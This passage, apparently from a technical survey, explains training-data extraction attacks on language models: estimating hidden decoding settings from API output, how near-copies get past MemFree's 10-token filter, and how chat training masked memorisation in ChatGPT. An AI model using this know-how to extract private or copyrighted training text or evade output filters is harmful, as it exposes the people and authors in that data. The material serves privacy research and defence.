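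The API limit here is the number of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities a user can see, which the paper calls $m$. A true token ranked within the top $m$ counts at the worst-case value, $1/r$. A token ranked lower counts at its ordinary probability at temperature 1, which is never higher than $1/r$ and usually far lower. A smaller $m$ reduces the estimate because the calculation assumes that an attacker who can't see a token's rank can't choose settings to suit it. This is reasonable, but it makes the result an estimate instead of a strict limit, because a user who could still set k and the temperature might happen on good values.

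As the first section described, several providers have since gone further and fixed the settings. In the 50-token example, extracting the suffix takes 659 queries on average when plain sampling is the only option. The worst-case attacker, who doesn't exist, needs 15, so fixing the settings adds about 5.5 bits. An actual attacker who could choose one k and one temperature would need about 450 queries at best, or 174 with a well-chosen top-p, so removing the choice multiplies the number of queries by between 1.5 and 4. Fixed settings therefore strengthen the guarantee a provider can offer much more than they increase the number of queries in a real attack.

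Liu and colleagues also suggest watching for series of queries that look like extraction attempts. They and Hayes and colleagues both suggest limiting how many queries each customer can send. These two measures make every passage harder to extract by the same factor, whatever the ranks of its tokens.

### Where the limit does not apply

The limit applies to decoding rules that drop the lowest-ranked tokens and then sample at random from the rest. It does not apply to beam search. In the example near the start, the limit would have capped the chance of choosing "floor", the second-ranked token, at one half, but a beam of two chose it every time because the text after it was more probable. A text-only attacker can't run beam search, but the limit would not hold for an API that offered it, or for one that let users raise the scores of chosen tokens.

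The method works badly for short secrets. If a model knows nothing about a random four-digit code and writes each digit as a separate token, each digit's rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, and the product of the four ranks is typically about 420. The rank limit therefore allows extraction in about 420 queries, although blind guessing would take thousands. The error arises because the imagined attacker chooses k from the rank of each true digit, which reveals part of the answer. Liu and colleagues advise against using very short sequences, partly because a short suffix may repeat words from its prefix.

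*The Secret Sharer* (2018) has a better measure for such cases. It ranks the whole secret against every other candidate of the same form, and defines

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates. If a nine-digit number is the model's most probable choice among all billion possibilities, its exposure is 29.9 bits. A number that the model never saw will typically have an exposure of about 1. Because the ranking covers complete secrets, a lucky rank for one digit counts for little. But the method needs a list of all the candidates, which exists for account numbers and not for paragraphs of prose.

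The limit also covers only exact copies, so a reply that gives the handball player's career word for word but with the wrong Olympic year counts as a failure. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 50-token suffix has about 1.6 million variants that differ in one token and more than a trillion that differ in two, too many to add up their probabilities one by one. Liu and colleagues partly address this. If similar texts have similar probabilities, which they checked by sampling, then a defence that lowers the probability of a passage far enough also lowers the average probability of its near-copies. Cooper and colleagues estimate the total probability of the near-copies directly, using a form of beam search that follows only the tokens the decoding rule would allow. Their method gives a guaranteed minimum for this total and takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. It complements the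 rank limit, which gives a maximum for the probability of the exact copy, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

The largest gap is that the definition of (l, b)-inextractability covers any attacker with any prompt, but the calculation uses only one prompt, the full text before the suffix. That prompt did best in the paper's comparison on GPT-2, but the result may not carry over to chat models. If an untested prompt moved the true tokens up the ranking, the actual value of $b$ would be lower than the calculated one. The 0.03% figure for the tuned model depends on no such prompt existing.

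## Working out a hidden decoding rule from the text

The rank limit covers every setting a service could use, but a real service uses one decoding rule and often doesn't disclose it. This matters most when a test finds nothing. The invented passage with one hard position appears in a third of replies at a top-p of 0.61 and in none at 0.60. An auditor who finds no match in a thousand queries can't tell whether the model never memorised the passage or the decoding rule excludes one of the passage's tokens.

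Sampling a model's output can reveal much of its decoding rule. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues estimated k or p from the words a service returned. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023), Naseh, Krishna and colleagues also estimated temperature and beam size. To illustrate the commercial risk, they calculated that a company could spend $63,000 on human reviewers to compare nine decoding settings, and a competitor could then copy the best one for a few dollars.

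### Counting words to find k

The method starts with a prompt that has many plausible next words. Ippolito and colleagues used "List of nouns chosen completely randomly:" followed by 16 random nouns, and a similar prompt for adverbs. They sampled one word at a time and counted the different words. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, a 41st word can never appear, so the count rises to 40 and stays there. They sampled in batches of 100 per prompt and stopped when the two counts agreed and every word had appeared at least twice. If that had not happened after 3,200 samples per prompt, they averaged the two counts.

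It is hard to know when the count of distinct words has stopped rising. If all k allowed words are equally likely, seeing every one takes $k(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k)$ samples on average, or 171 for k = 40. Drawing $2k\ln k$ samples, or 296 for k = 40, finds them all with probability at least $1-1/k$. In practice the words are not equally likely, and the number of samples needed depends mainly on the rarest allowed word. As with extracting a passage, having a 95% chance of seeing a word of probability $q$ takes about $3/q$ samples.

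In the earlier example, "The keys are on the" had five possible next words, and "moon" was the least likely. Suppose the service uses k = 5, which allows all five words.

| Temperature | Chance of "moon" | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.26% | 1,133 |
| 0.25 | 0.0012% | About 248,000 |

At a temperature of 0.5, someone who stops after 100 samples will miss "moon" 77% of the time and conclude that k is 4 or less. Naseh and colleagues used more queries at a lower temperature. With top-k alone, they sent 1,000 queries for k = 40 and 8,000 for k = 100. With top-k and a temperature of 0.8, they sent 2,000 and 20,000.

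### Using frequencies to find temperature and p

Estimating temperature and p also requires the probabilities that the model gave each word before the decoding rule changed them. Call these $P_i$, and let $f_i$ be the share of replies in which word $i$ appears. Temperature raises every probability to the power $1/T$. Truncation then rescales all the surviving words by the same factor, which cancels when one frequency is divided by another. This gives

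$$T=\frac{\ln(P_i/P_j)}{\ln(f_i/f_j)}$$

for any two surviving words, whether or not the service also uses top-k or top-p. The attacker next applies this temperature to the model's probabilities and divides the result for any word by its observed frequency. The answer is the total probability of the words that survived the cut, which is the estimate of p. The table applies both steps to the "keys" example, with enough samples to make the frequencies exact.

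| Hidden rule | table | floor | chair | roof | moon | Estimated T | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 55.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 55.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73.4% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5, then p = 0.9 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

In the first row the estimate is 0.90 although the true p is 0.8, because any p above 0.75 and up to 0.90 keeps the same three words. Prompts with different probabilities would narrow the range.

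The first two rows are identical, so more samples from this prompt can't distinguish top-p from top-k. Ippolito and colleagues distinguished them by comparing two prompts with very different numbers of plausible answers. With k = 3, a prompt for a list of random nouns still produces only three different words, whereas top-p at 0.8 allows hundreds or thousands.

The estimates also contain sampling error. At a temperature of 1, the estimate in this example would typically be off by about 0.11 with 1,000 samples and 0.035 with 10,000. Naseh and colleagues likewise found that 1,000 queries were too few and 10,000 were about enough.

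They used a different test for services that always give the same reply, and so must be using greedy decoding or beam search. The attacker asks for a reply of one token, then two, then three. Under greedy decoding, each longer reply begins with the shorter one, but beam search may change the earlier words. In one of their examples, "Students opened their doors to the public" became "Students opened their doors for the first time" when they asked for one more token. The test classified all 1,000 simulated services correctly.

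### Accuracy and cost on known systems

Ippolito and colleagues tested their estimate of k on 100 systems per model, each with a random k between 1 and 500. They got k exactly right for 44% of the systems built on GPT-2 XL and none built on BLOOM 3B, another open model. For all four models, between 71% and 81% of estimates were within five of the true value. Accuracy was very good for k below 100 and declined above 300. The cap on samples probably explains the decline, since $2k\ln k$ exceeds the cap of 3,200 once k passes about 283. The average errors in the paper, from 0.9 to 2.3, look too small. On GPT-2 XL a fifth of the estimates were off by at least six, which alone would make the average at least 1.2. Overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out in the averages.

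To estimate p, they used two prompts whose likely answers are the months of the year and the days of March, with 3,000 samples each. They took the reference probabilities from either the smallest GPT-2 or GPT-3 Davinci. The table shows how often the estimate was within 0.05 of the true p.

| Model behind the service | GPT-2 as reference | GPT-3 Davinci as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 93% | 8% |
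| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 7% |
| Pythia 2.7B | 88% | 7% |
| BLOOM 3B | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 23% | 51% |

The true values were random numbers between 0 and 1, so someone who always guessed 0.5 would be within 0.05 of the true value about 10% of the time. With GPT-3 Davinci as the reference for the other models, the method did no better than always guessing 0.5. GPT-2 was a good reference for Pythia and BLOOM but a poor one for Davinci.

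Naseh and colleagues reported much smaller errors, usually about 0.01 for both temperature and p on GPT-2, and they identified the type of rule correctly for all 100 simulated services in a final test. These results are a best case because they had the target model's own probabilities. They never attacked a service run by someone else. In the worst case their procedure needs about 400,000 queries of five tokens each, which cost between $0.80 and $40 on the four versions of GPT-3 then on sale. The same two million tokens would cost between $16 and $80 at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, before any charge for reasoning.

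They also tested a defence in which the service replaces one token in ten with a random choice from the most probable ones. With this defence in place, they estimated a temperature of 0.8 as 0.92 and a top-p of 0.8 as 0.90, and the text became only slightly less predictable. The defence would probably hinder extraction more than it hinders this kind of measurement, because only about 0.5% of 50-token passages would have no replacements.

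### ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23

Ippolito and colleagues queried ChatGPT, the only closed service in either study, through its website in the releases of 15 December 2022 and 9 January 2023. When they repeatedly asked it to report the roll of a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. They estimated p from four prompts.

| Prompt | Samples | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|
| Month of a visit | 200 | 0.84 |
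| Day in March | 125 | 0.74 |
| Twenty-sided die | 115 | 0.79 |
| Hundred-sided die | 500 | 0.86 |

The average is 0.81, which they could not check. If it is right, ChatGPT always picked the model's top-ranked token when that token's probability was above 0.81. This would help an attacker recover a passage whose tokens all rank first, but would make it impossible to recover a passage if the model gave a wrong token a probability above 0.81 at any position.

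There are two reasons to think the estimate was too low. ChatGPT's probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers substituted those of whichever of five GPT-3 versions best matched its answers. If chat training had made ChatGPT favour a few answers more strongly than GPT-3 did, some numbers would have been missing from the samples even without a cut-off, and the method would have wrongly counted them as cut off. The samples were also small. An answer with a 1% chance fails to appear in 125 samples 28% of the time, and the two prompts with the most samples gave the two highest estimates.

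In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gave the top-p for Claude as typically 0.99 or 0.999. These values cut off very little probability, so the cut-off is less likely to explain a failure to extract a passage from Claude than it would be at 0.81. A method accurate to 0.05 could not have distinguished either value from no cut-off.

### Combined rules and rules that change

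When a service uses top-k and top-p together, the rule that leaves fewer words applies at each position. Prompts with many plausible answers therefore reveal k, while those with few reveal p. A test designed for only one rule will find different word counts for different prompts and misidentify the combination as top-p alone.

Naseh and colleagues looked for the k that best explained the frequencies from two prompts together. Their calculation assumes that top-p keeps the same total probability at both positions, which is only roughly true, as the 0.90 in the "keys" example shows. They estimated k as 28 or 29 when it was 30, and as 35 or 38 when it was 40. An auditor who relied on the estimate of 35 would rule out passages containing a token ranked 36 to 40, although the service could produce them.

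The test can also give a wrong result when a service isn't trying to hide its decoding rule. Ippolito and colleagues point out that returning stored replies or reusing random seeds makes sampling look like greedy decoding. If a service spreads queries over several models that each decode greedily, the output looks like top-k sampling with a small k.

Anthropic reported that its service had such problems in August and September 2025. Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour, went to servers configured for a different purpose, and a user's later requests tended to go to the same servers. A compiler bug, which Anthropic confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5, also sometimes excluded the most probable token. Memorised passages consist mostly of top-ranked tokens, so an extraction test run during that fault could have failed even if the model had memorised the text.

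In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present an inexpensive way to detect changes to LLM APIs. They looked for very short prompts after which the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, because at temperature zero even a tiny change to the model can alter which one appears. They then sent these prompts to 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched Together AI's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. The method detects a change but does not identify whether it was in the weights, the hardware or the decoding rule.

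On 76% of 131 endpoints, at least one prompt produced varying replies at temperature zero. Naseh and colleagues' procedure begins by treating any variation as evidence of random sampling, so it would misclassify some of these endpoints.

### Newer methods and newer models

Later methods use whole replies instead of single words. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, finds the temperature $\hat T$ at which

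$$\sum_i \ell_i(x_i)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[\ell_i]$$

where $\ell_i(x_i)$ is the logit of the token that appears at position $i$, and the right-hand side adds up the average logits expected from sampling at $\hat T$. Every token contributes, so one long reply can replace many short queries. On 200-token texts, most models estimated their own temperature well in the middle of the range. The method failed at low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text. When one model estimated another's temperature, the result was often good within a family such as Qwen or Llama, but for some pairs it bore almost no relation to the true value.

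In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare one reply from the service with 100 from a local copy of the same model, for each of 100 prompts. On Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B, the test could detect changes in temperature or top-p, but it does not identify which one changed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) could tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 within a few thousand tokens of Llama 3.1 8B output, but the provider has to share the random seed. Both methods need the model's weights, so they work for auditing companies that host open models, but not for GPT or Claude.

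Providers of closed models sometimes disclose part of the decoding rule. According to an error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 nano accepts only the default temperature, 1. Other services accept a setting but do not apply it, as OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns for Claude Opus 4.7. A user can detect this by sampling the same prompt repeatedly at two temperatures and checking whether the output frequencies differ.

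Counting different answers is an unreliable way to estimate k when a model reasons before answering. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a study of bias in models asked to flip a coin, points out that token probabilities after reasoning describe the answer given that reasoning, not the answer's overall chance. With k = 2, one line of reasoning might leave "table" and "floor" as the top two words and another might leave "chair" and "roof", so counting over many replies would give four. Chauvin and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the first word of the reasoning, but they could not test two endpoints that hid it. GPT-6 Astra always reasons before it replies, so the number of different answers it gives does not set a lower bound on k.

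## Blocking exact copies, and near-copies that remain

Top-k and top-p remove tokens based on rank or probability, regardless of what text they would complete. A provider that has the training data can also remove any token that would complete a sequence in that data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022) built a rule of this kind, called MemFree decoding, and measured how much memorised text still came out.

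### Removing the token that completes a copy

Before the model adds a token, MemFree joins each candidate to the previous nine tokens and looks up the resulting 10-token sequence in a store of training text. If the sequence is there, MemFree sets the candidate's probability to zero.

The "keys" example shows the effect with sequences of five tokens instead of 10. If the training data contains "keys are on the table", the rule removes "table" after "The keys are on the". "Table" had a probability of 50%, and rescaling gives "floor" 50%, "chair" 30%, "roof" 14% and "moon" 6%. The removal happens before any top-k cut, so top-k with k = 2 would choose between "floor" and "chair", and greedy decoding would take "floor".

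A simpler method is to check the finished reply and generate it again if it matches the training data. If the text is strongly memorised, the model may return the same passage every time, leaving the user with no reply. The method also misses a reply that copies most of a passage and then departs from it, since the reply as a whole matches nothing. MemFree avoids both problems by checking every position.

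### Storing the training text

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every candidate token would be too slow, so the software takes three shortcuts. It checks only the sequence that ends in the new token, since it has already checked the earlier ones. It covers only sequences that occur at least 10 times in the training data, because models mostly memorise repeated text. It records them in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item is in a set without storing the item itself.

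A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a sequence, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the sequence into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look a sequence up, it computes the same positions. If any of those bits is zero, the sequence was never added. If all are one, the sequence is probably in the set, but other sequences may have set the same bits by chance. The filter therefore never misses a stored sequence but sometimes gives a false alarm. For $N$ sequences and a false alarm rate of $q$, it needs

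$$m=\frac{-N\ln q}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. Ippolito and colleagues accepted a rate of 1%, which takes seven hash functions and about 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequences are. Storing 10 tokens directly would take about 160 bits. Their filter for the Pile was 1.6 GB, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences. A filter with every 10-token sequence in the Pile, including those that occur only once, would be 40.5 GB.

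### What blocking costs

The lookups take almost no time. One processor core did 10,000 in 49.8 milliseconds. The most candidates blocked in any of 6,000 test replies was 1,111, which would add about six milliseconds.

False alarms are a bigger drawback. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, about 40% of 50-token replies would lose at least one harmless token. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would cut that share to about 5% while making the filter only 50% larger.

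Blocking a sequence that really is in the training data can also be unwelcome, because some 10-token sequences are names. The filter blocked "Paris Saint-Germain F.C." and the full titles of several US laws. To find the worst case, Ippolito and colleagues counted how many reference answers from 18 standard language tasks contained a blocked sequence, which would prevent a model from giving the answer word for word. The share was 1.1% for short factual questions, 18.5% for one-sentence news summaries and 88.6% for summaries of US bills.

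The last figure is high partly because long answers give false alarms more chances to occur. Only 3.0% of the 10-token sequences in the bill summaries were in the filter, and about a third of those were probably false alarms. For summaries of scientific papers, the share was 1.38%, barely above the false alarm rate. The problem was more serious in languages other than English. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English and splits words in other languages into many tokens, so 10 tokens may cover only two or three words. In one Russian task, the filter contained 42.9% of all sequences.

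### What still came out

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo models of up to 6 billion weights. They used passages from the Pile, many of them repeated often in the training data, that Carlini and colleagues had used to study prefix length. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and generated the next 50 with greedy decoding. Without the filter, the largest model completed more than 12,000 of 30,000 passages exactly. With it, the model completed four, all of which occurred fewer than 10 times in the Pile and so were missing from the filter.

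This is a very good result for repeated text, but it is weaker evidence about private text, which often occurs only once or twice. To cover such text, a provider would need the full 40.5 GB version, which is still small next to a large model. Phone numbers and short passwords can be shorter than 10 tokens, and even the full version would block one that short only if the words before it also matched the training data.

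Near-copies were much more common. The researchers compared each reply with the true continuation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share. With the filter on, the average stayed near 0.6 for all four model sizes. In many replies, the model changed one token when the filter required it, then returned to the original text. It misspelled "Wildlife" as "Wildife", made "claim" plural and replaced "said" with "answered". In one passage copied from a web page, the filter blocked the usual start of a link, and the model wrote a different start and then an email address. The researchers also found that GitHub Copilot, a deployed code assistant, could still produce slightly altered memorised code with its matching filter on.

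So much text survives because the filter checks sequences of 10 tokens. Once the model changes one token, every 10-token sequence that includes the change is new, so the next nine tokens can follow the original. A reply can therefore pass the filter with one change in every 10 tokens. In a 50-token reply to a genuine prefix, five changes are enough, at positions 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41, and the other 45 tokens can all be correct. Most of the test replies needed fewer than five changes, partly because many departed from the training text on their own.

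In 0.16% of cases, the filter raised a reply's similarity to the original by more than 0.1. This probably happened where greedy decoding would have switched from the passage to another memorised phrase. With that phrase blocked, the model would have output its second-ranked token, which matched the original.

Some of the near-copies that remain aren't evidence of memorisation. Many of the closest were lists of numbers, such as a count from 293 to 312, which a model could continue without having seen that list. The researchers counted text as a near-copy if its BLEU score was above 0.75, and warned that a human reader might disagree in some cases. By that measure, without any filter, near-copies and exact copies together were up to twice as common as exact copies alone.

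### Newer defences against near-copies

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) later compared MemFree with their own method on larger models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout), using passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They scored copying on six measures, four of them sensitive to near-copies. A reduction of 0% meant the model copied as much as it did without protection, and 100% meant it copied as little as a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They set the threshold at 75%.

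Comparing against two small models gave six pairs, and MemFree reached the threshold for one, Llama 3.1 70B against the weaker small model. The table compares methods on that pair, using the best settings that reached the threshold. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model. Accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supported, and fluency is a language model's grade from 1 to 5.

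| Method | Accuracy | Fluency | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | 37% | 3.18 | None |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.77 | 1.3 times |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 | 1.1 times |
| Small model alone | 9% | 3.00 | Not applicable |

The test put MemFree at a disadvantage because its blocklist held one passage per prompt, retrieved from a collection of books, while the original filter covered the whole training set. The researchers also had a competing method of their own. Still, both studies found that MemFree left a lot of near-copying, and in this test the stricter settings also made the text worse.

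Anchored Decoding doesn't look anything up. At each position it combines the next-token probabilities of the large model, $p_r$, and the small one, $p_s$:

$$p(v)\propto p_s(v)^{w}\,p_r(v)^{1-w}$$

The weight $w$ is the smallest that keeps the result within a set distance of the small model. When the large model is reproducing a novel, the two models' predictions differ sharply, so $w$ rises and the output mostly follows the small model. Where the predictions are similar, the large model's stay almost unchanged, and the unused part of the allowed distance carries over to later tokens.

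Unlike a blocklist, the limit covers near-copies as well as exact copies. In the strictest version of the method, with a total allowance of $K$, no set of replies can be more than $e^K$ times as likely as it would be from the small model. How much this protects against copying depends on $K$. If the small model gave each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 5%, the whole passage would have a probability of about $e^{-600}$. An allowance of 1 per token would limit the combined model's probability of producing the passage to about $e^{-400}$, but an allowance of 3 would not limit it at all. The researchers tried allowances from 0.1 to 20. Their main version limits only the average distance between the models, so its guarantee for any single passage is weaker.

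### Edit distance

BLEU is a rough measure of similarity, and it doesn't measure how often a near-copy will appear. Cooper and colleagues used edit distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If each word is a token, "I saw the old dog run" becomes "I saw the dog run fast" in two edits, by deleting "old" and adding "fast". Comparing the sentences position by position gives three mismatches, because the deletion shifts every later word. The difference between the two counts can be much larger in long passages. One near-copy of a *Gatsby* passage differed from the original by two edits but at 22 of its 32 positions.

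They count a text as near-verbatim if it is within five edits of a true 50-token suffix. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the total probability of all such texts:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon}=\sum_{v:\;\text{dist}(v,s)\le\varepsilon}P_\phi(v\mid\text{prefix})$$

where $s$ is the true suffix, $\varepsilon$ is the number of edits allowed and $P_\phi$ is the probability of the text $v$ under the decoding rule. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the ordinary extraction probability, $p_z$.

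For the *Gatsby* passage on Llama 1 13B described earlier, the exact suffix has a probability of 0.143. Adding the altered version that greedy decoding returns (0.148) and one other close variant (0.067) gives 0.358. The variants that the researchers found within five edits have a total probability of at least 0.716, and most differ from the original only in punctuation. An attacker needs 20 queries for a 95% chance of getting the exact text, but only three if a near-copy is acceptable.

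### Why sampling is an expensive way to measure this

A text-only tester has to estimate this probability by sampling, as with exact copies. At a probability of 1%, the 300 samples that will very likely show one near-copy are too few to measure how often it appears. They would contain three on average, and a particular run could easily contain one or six, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. To keep the typical error to a fraction $\eta$ of the true value $p$, the tester needs about

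$$M\approx\frac{1-p}{\eta^2\,p}$$

samples. For an error of 10%, that is 9,900 samples at a probability of 1% and the 100,000 mentioned earlier at 0.1%. These figures are for one passage. Cooper and colleagues divided *Gatsby* into 13,390 overlapping passages, and 100,000 queries for each would cost about $3.2 million at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier.

### A guaranteed minimum from beam search

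Their beam search, mentioned earlier as a complement to the rank limit, avoids this cost. With top-k sampling at k = 40 and a beam of 20, it works as follows:

1. For each of the 20 partial texts, take the 40 most probable next tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, as top-k sampling would.
2. Multiply each token's probability by that of the partial text before it, which gives 800 longer texts with exact probabilities.
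3. Keep the 20 most probable and repeat. After the last token, keep all 800.
4. Add up the probabilities of the finished texts that are within five edits of the true suffix.

The total can't exceed the true near-verbatim probability, because it counts each text once, at its exact probability. It may fall short, because the search discards many texts. An optional check drops partial texts that can no longer finish within five edits, which leaves more room for the others and lets the search stop early on passages the model hasn't memorised.

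The search suits memorised text because such text stays near the top of the rankings. For a 50-token text to have a probability of at least 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least about 0.87, and at least 41 of its tokens must rank first. The beam can't drop a partial text with a probability above 1/21 (about 4.8%), because the 20 texts that displaced it would each be at least as probable, and the total would exceed one. Less probable texts may be dropped.

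The table compares the computation for one passage with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.

| Method | Tokens the model processes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the true suffix | 100 | Exact probability of a verbatim copy |
| Beam search | 1,030 | Guaranteed minimum for near-copies |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 | 95% chance of seeing a near-copy with probability 0.1% |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 | Estimate of a 0.1% probability to within about 10% |

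For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the beam search on Llama 2 7B gave a minimum probability of about 0.01 for generating a near-copy, which was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Twenty samples take as much compute as the search, but would probably contain no near-copy.

At every position, the beam search needs the model's probabilities for the 40 most likely tokens after each of 20 texts. None of the commercial APIs described earlier returned that many, so only providers and researchers with open models can use this low-compute measurement.

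### How much exact tests miss

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. They tested OLMo 2 32B on the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data. The beam search found 1.42% extractable verbatim and 2.57% near-verbatim, but it missed 19 verbatim passages. Scoring the true suffixes directly includes them and gives a verbatim rate of 1.61%, which is the fair figure to compare with 2.57%. The table gives the same comparison for two other kinds of text.

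| Model and text | Verbatim, scored directly | Near-verbatim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 1.61% | 2.57% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 6.52% | 7.80% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 20.91% | 32.3% |

Near-copies add about 60% to the count for Wikipedia, 50% for *Gatsby* and only 20% for the emails. For the largest Pythia model, most of the near-verbatim probability of a typical extractable email also comes from the exact text. An exact test therefore measures extraction fairly well for these emails but poorly for the novel.

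Llama 2 70B had 1,606 passages of *Gatsby* that were extractable only as near-copies. For 1,289 of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because at least one true token ranked outside the top 40. In one case, the model almost always changed the spacing after a dash and produced the near-copy with a probability of 0.777. A test for exact copies would record no risk for that passage. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book, in which case some of the near-copies could be exact copies of a different edition.

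They also tested the method on text that the models should not have seen. It found nothing in 2,000 emails from a 2007 collection or in three chapters of a book from 2025. Among 5,000 Wikipedia articles created after OLMo 2's training data ended, it flagged five across the three model sizes. All five contained wording that was online before then, such as the standard introduction to lists of Academy Award submissions. These results are good evidence that the extra passages were memorised, though some of the Wikipedia ones are probably stock wording too.

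### Which near-copies a filter would stop

These figures come from models without a filter, so they do not measure how much a filter would let through. A complete 10-token filter would stop most of the near-copies that Cooper and colleagues counted. Four or fewer edits divide a 50-token text into at most five runs of original text, at least one of which must be 10 tokens or longer. The *Gatsby* variants, which mostly change a punctuation mark, contain much longer runs than that. A filter that matched only whole 50-token passages would let nearly all of them through.

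A filter on short sequences therefore blocks more than exact copies of whole passages, and it slows the service very little. Text with a change every 10 tokens or so still gets past it, but that text will fail any search for a 50-token match, including the lookups that Nasr and colleagues used to confirm memorisation. An exact-match test of a filtered service would therefore find almost nothing, whether or not the model had memorised the text. Commercial providers do use output filters, and researchers encountered them in 2025 when they tried to extract thirteen books.

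For privacy, the location of the changes matters more than their number. The filter forces a change wherever a 10-token match would finish, regardless of which words are sensitive. A patient's name and diagnosis can both fall between two changes and come out intact. A forced change can also alter a digit of a phone number, and a reader of the reply could not tell.

Changing one word in 10 does little to protect an author's copyright. As He and colleagues note, US law protects a work's wording and not its facts, and 45 of every 50 tokens may still be the author's own. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which already looks for reworded text. It is hard to decide how close a match should be blocked, because looser matching also catches more text that the model composed itself, and each kind of writing has its own standard for what counts as a copy.

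## ChatGPT in 2023: training data from an aligned chatbot

Like the output filters described above, chat training can make a test for memorised text find almost nothing, but it does so by changing the model itself. The best-documented case is ChatGPT in 2023. Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training passages from it after the standard attack had found almost none.

### Why continuing a prefix fails on a chat model

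A base model has had only pre-training, which teaches it to continue text, so it tends to produce the second half of a memorised page when given the first half.

Companies turn a base model into an aligned model with further training on conversations, instructions and human ratings. This training teaches the model to answer the user and to decline some requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI has said that these include attempts to extract training data. The service also wraps each message in a chat template, and the model starts its reply after the marker that opens its own turn, so a user can't make it pick up in the middle of a sentence as a base model would.

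Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage about the BBC that broke off just before the number of staff, and asked it to continue. It replied that the user had not supplied the figure. They later showed that ChatGPT had memorised the passage.

Chat training can hide a memorised passage just by changing how replies begin. Suppose a base model gives the first token of a memorised suffix a probability of 0.9, and chat training cuts this to 0.001 because most replies now open differently. The probability of extracting the suffix falls 900-fold, even if every later token is as predictable as before.

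### The standard attack on 18 models

To find a normal leak rate, Nasr and colleagues ran the same procedure on 18 other models, using five-token prompts from Wikipedia. Nine were open models with public training data, from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama families. Eight, including GPT-2, had public weights but undisclosed or unavailable training data, and the researchers call these semi-closed. The last, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, was available only through an API. It follows instructions but does not hold conversations, so it is closer to a base model than ChatGPT is.

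The table gives the share of generated tokens that fell in a copied run of at least 50 tokens, and the number of different copied 50-token sequences found in a billion tokens of output. The researchers generated one twenty-fifth as much text with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to save money.

| Model | Training data public | Copied tokens | Different 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | Yes | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
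| Pythia 6.9B | Yes | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | Yes | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| LLaMA 65B | No | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon 40B | No | 0.122% | 199,520 |
| OPT 1.3B | No | 0.031% | 38,941 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | No | 0.852% | Not given |

They then tried the nearest equivalent on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and collected 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of the tokens were in a copied run, enough for at most 200 separate 50-token passages. This rate was lower than that of OPT 1.3B, a small model that had memorised little, and about a fortieth of the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. By this measure, ChatGPT looked like the most private model of the group.

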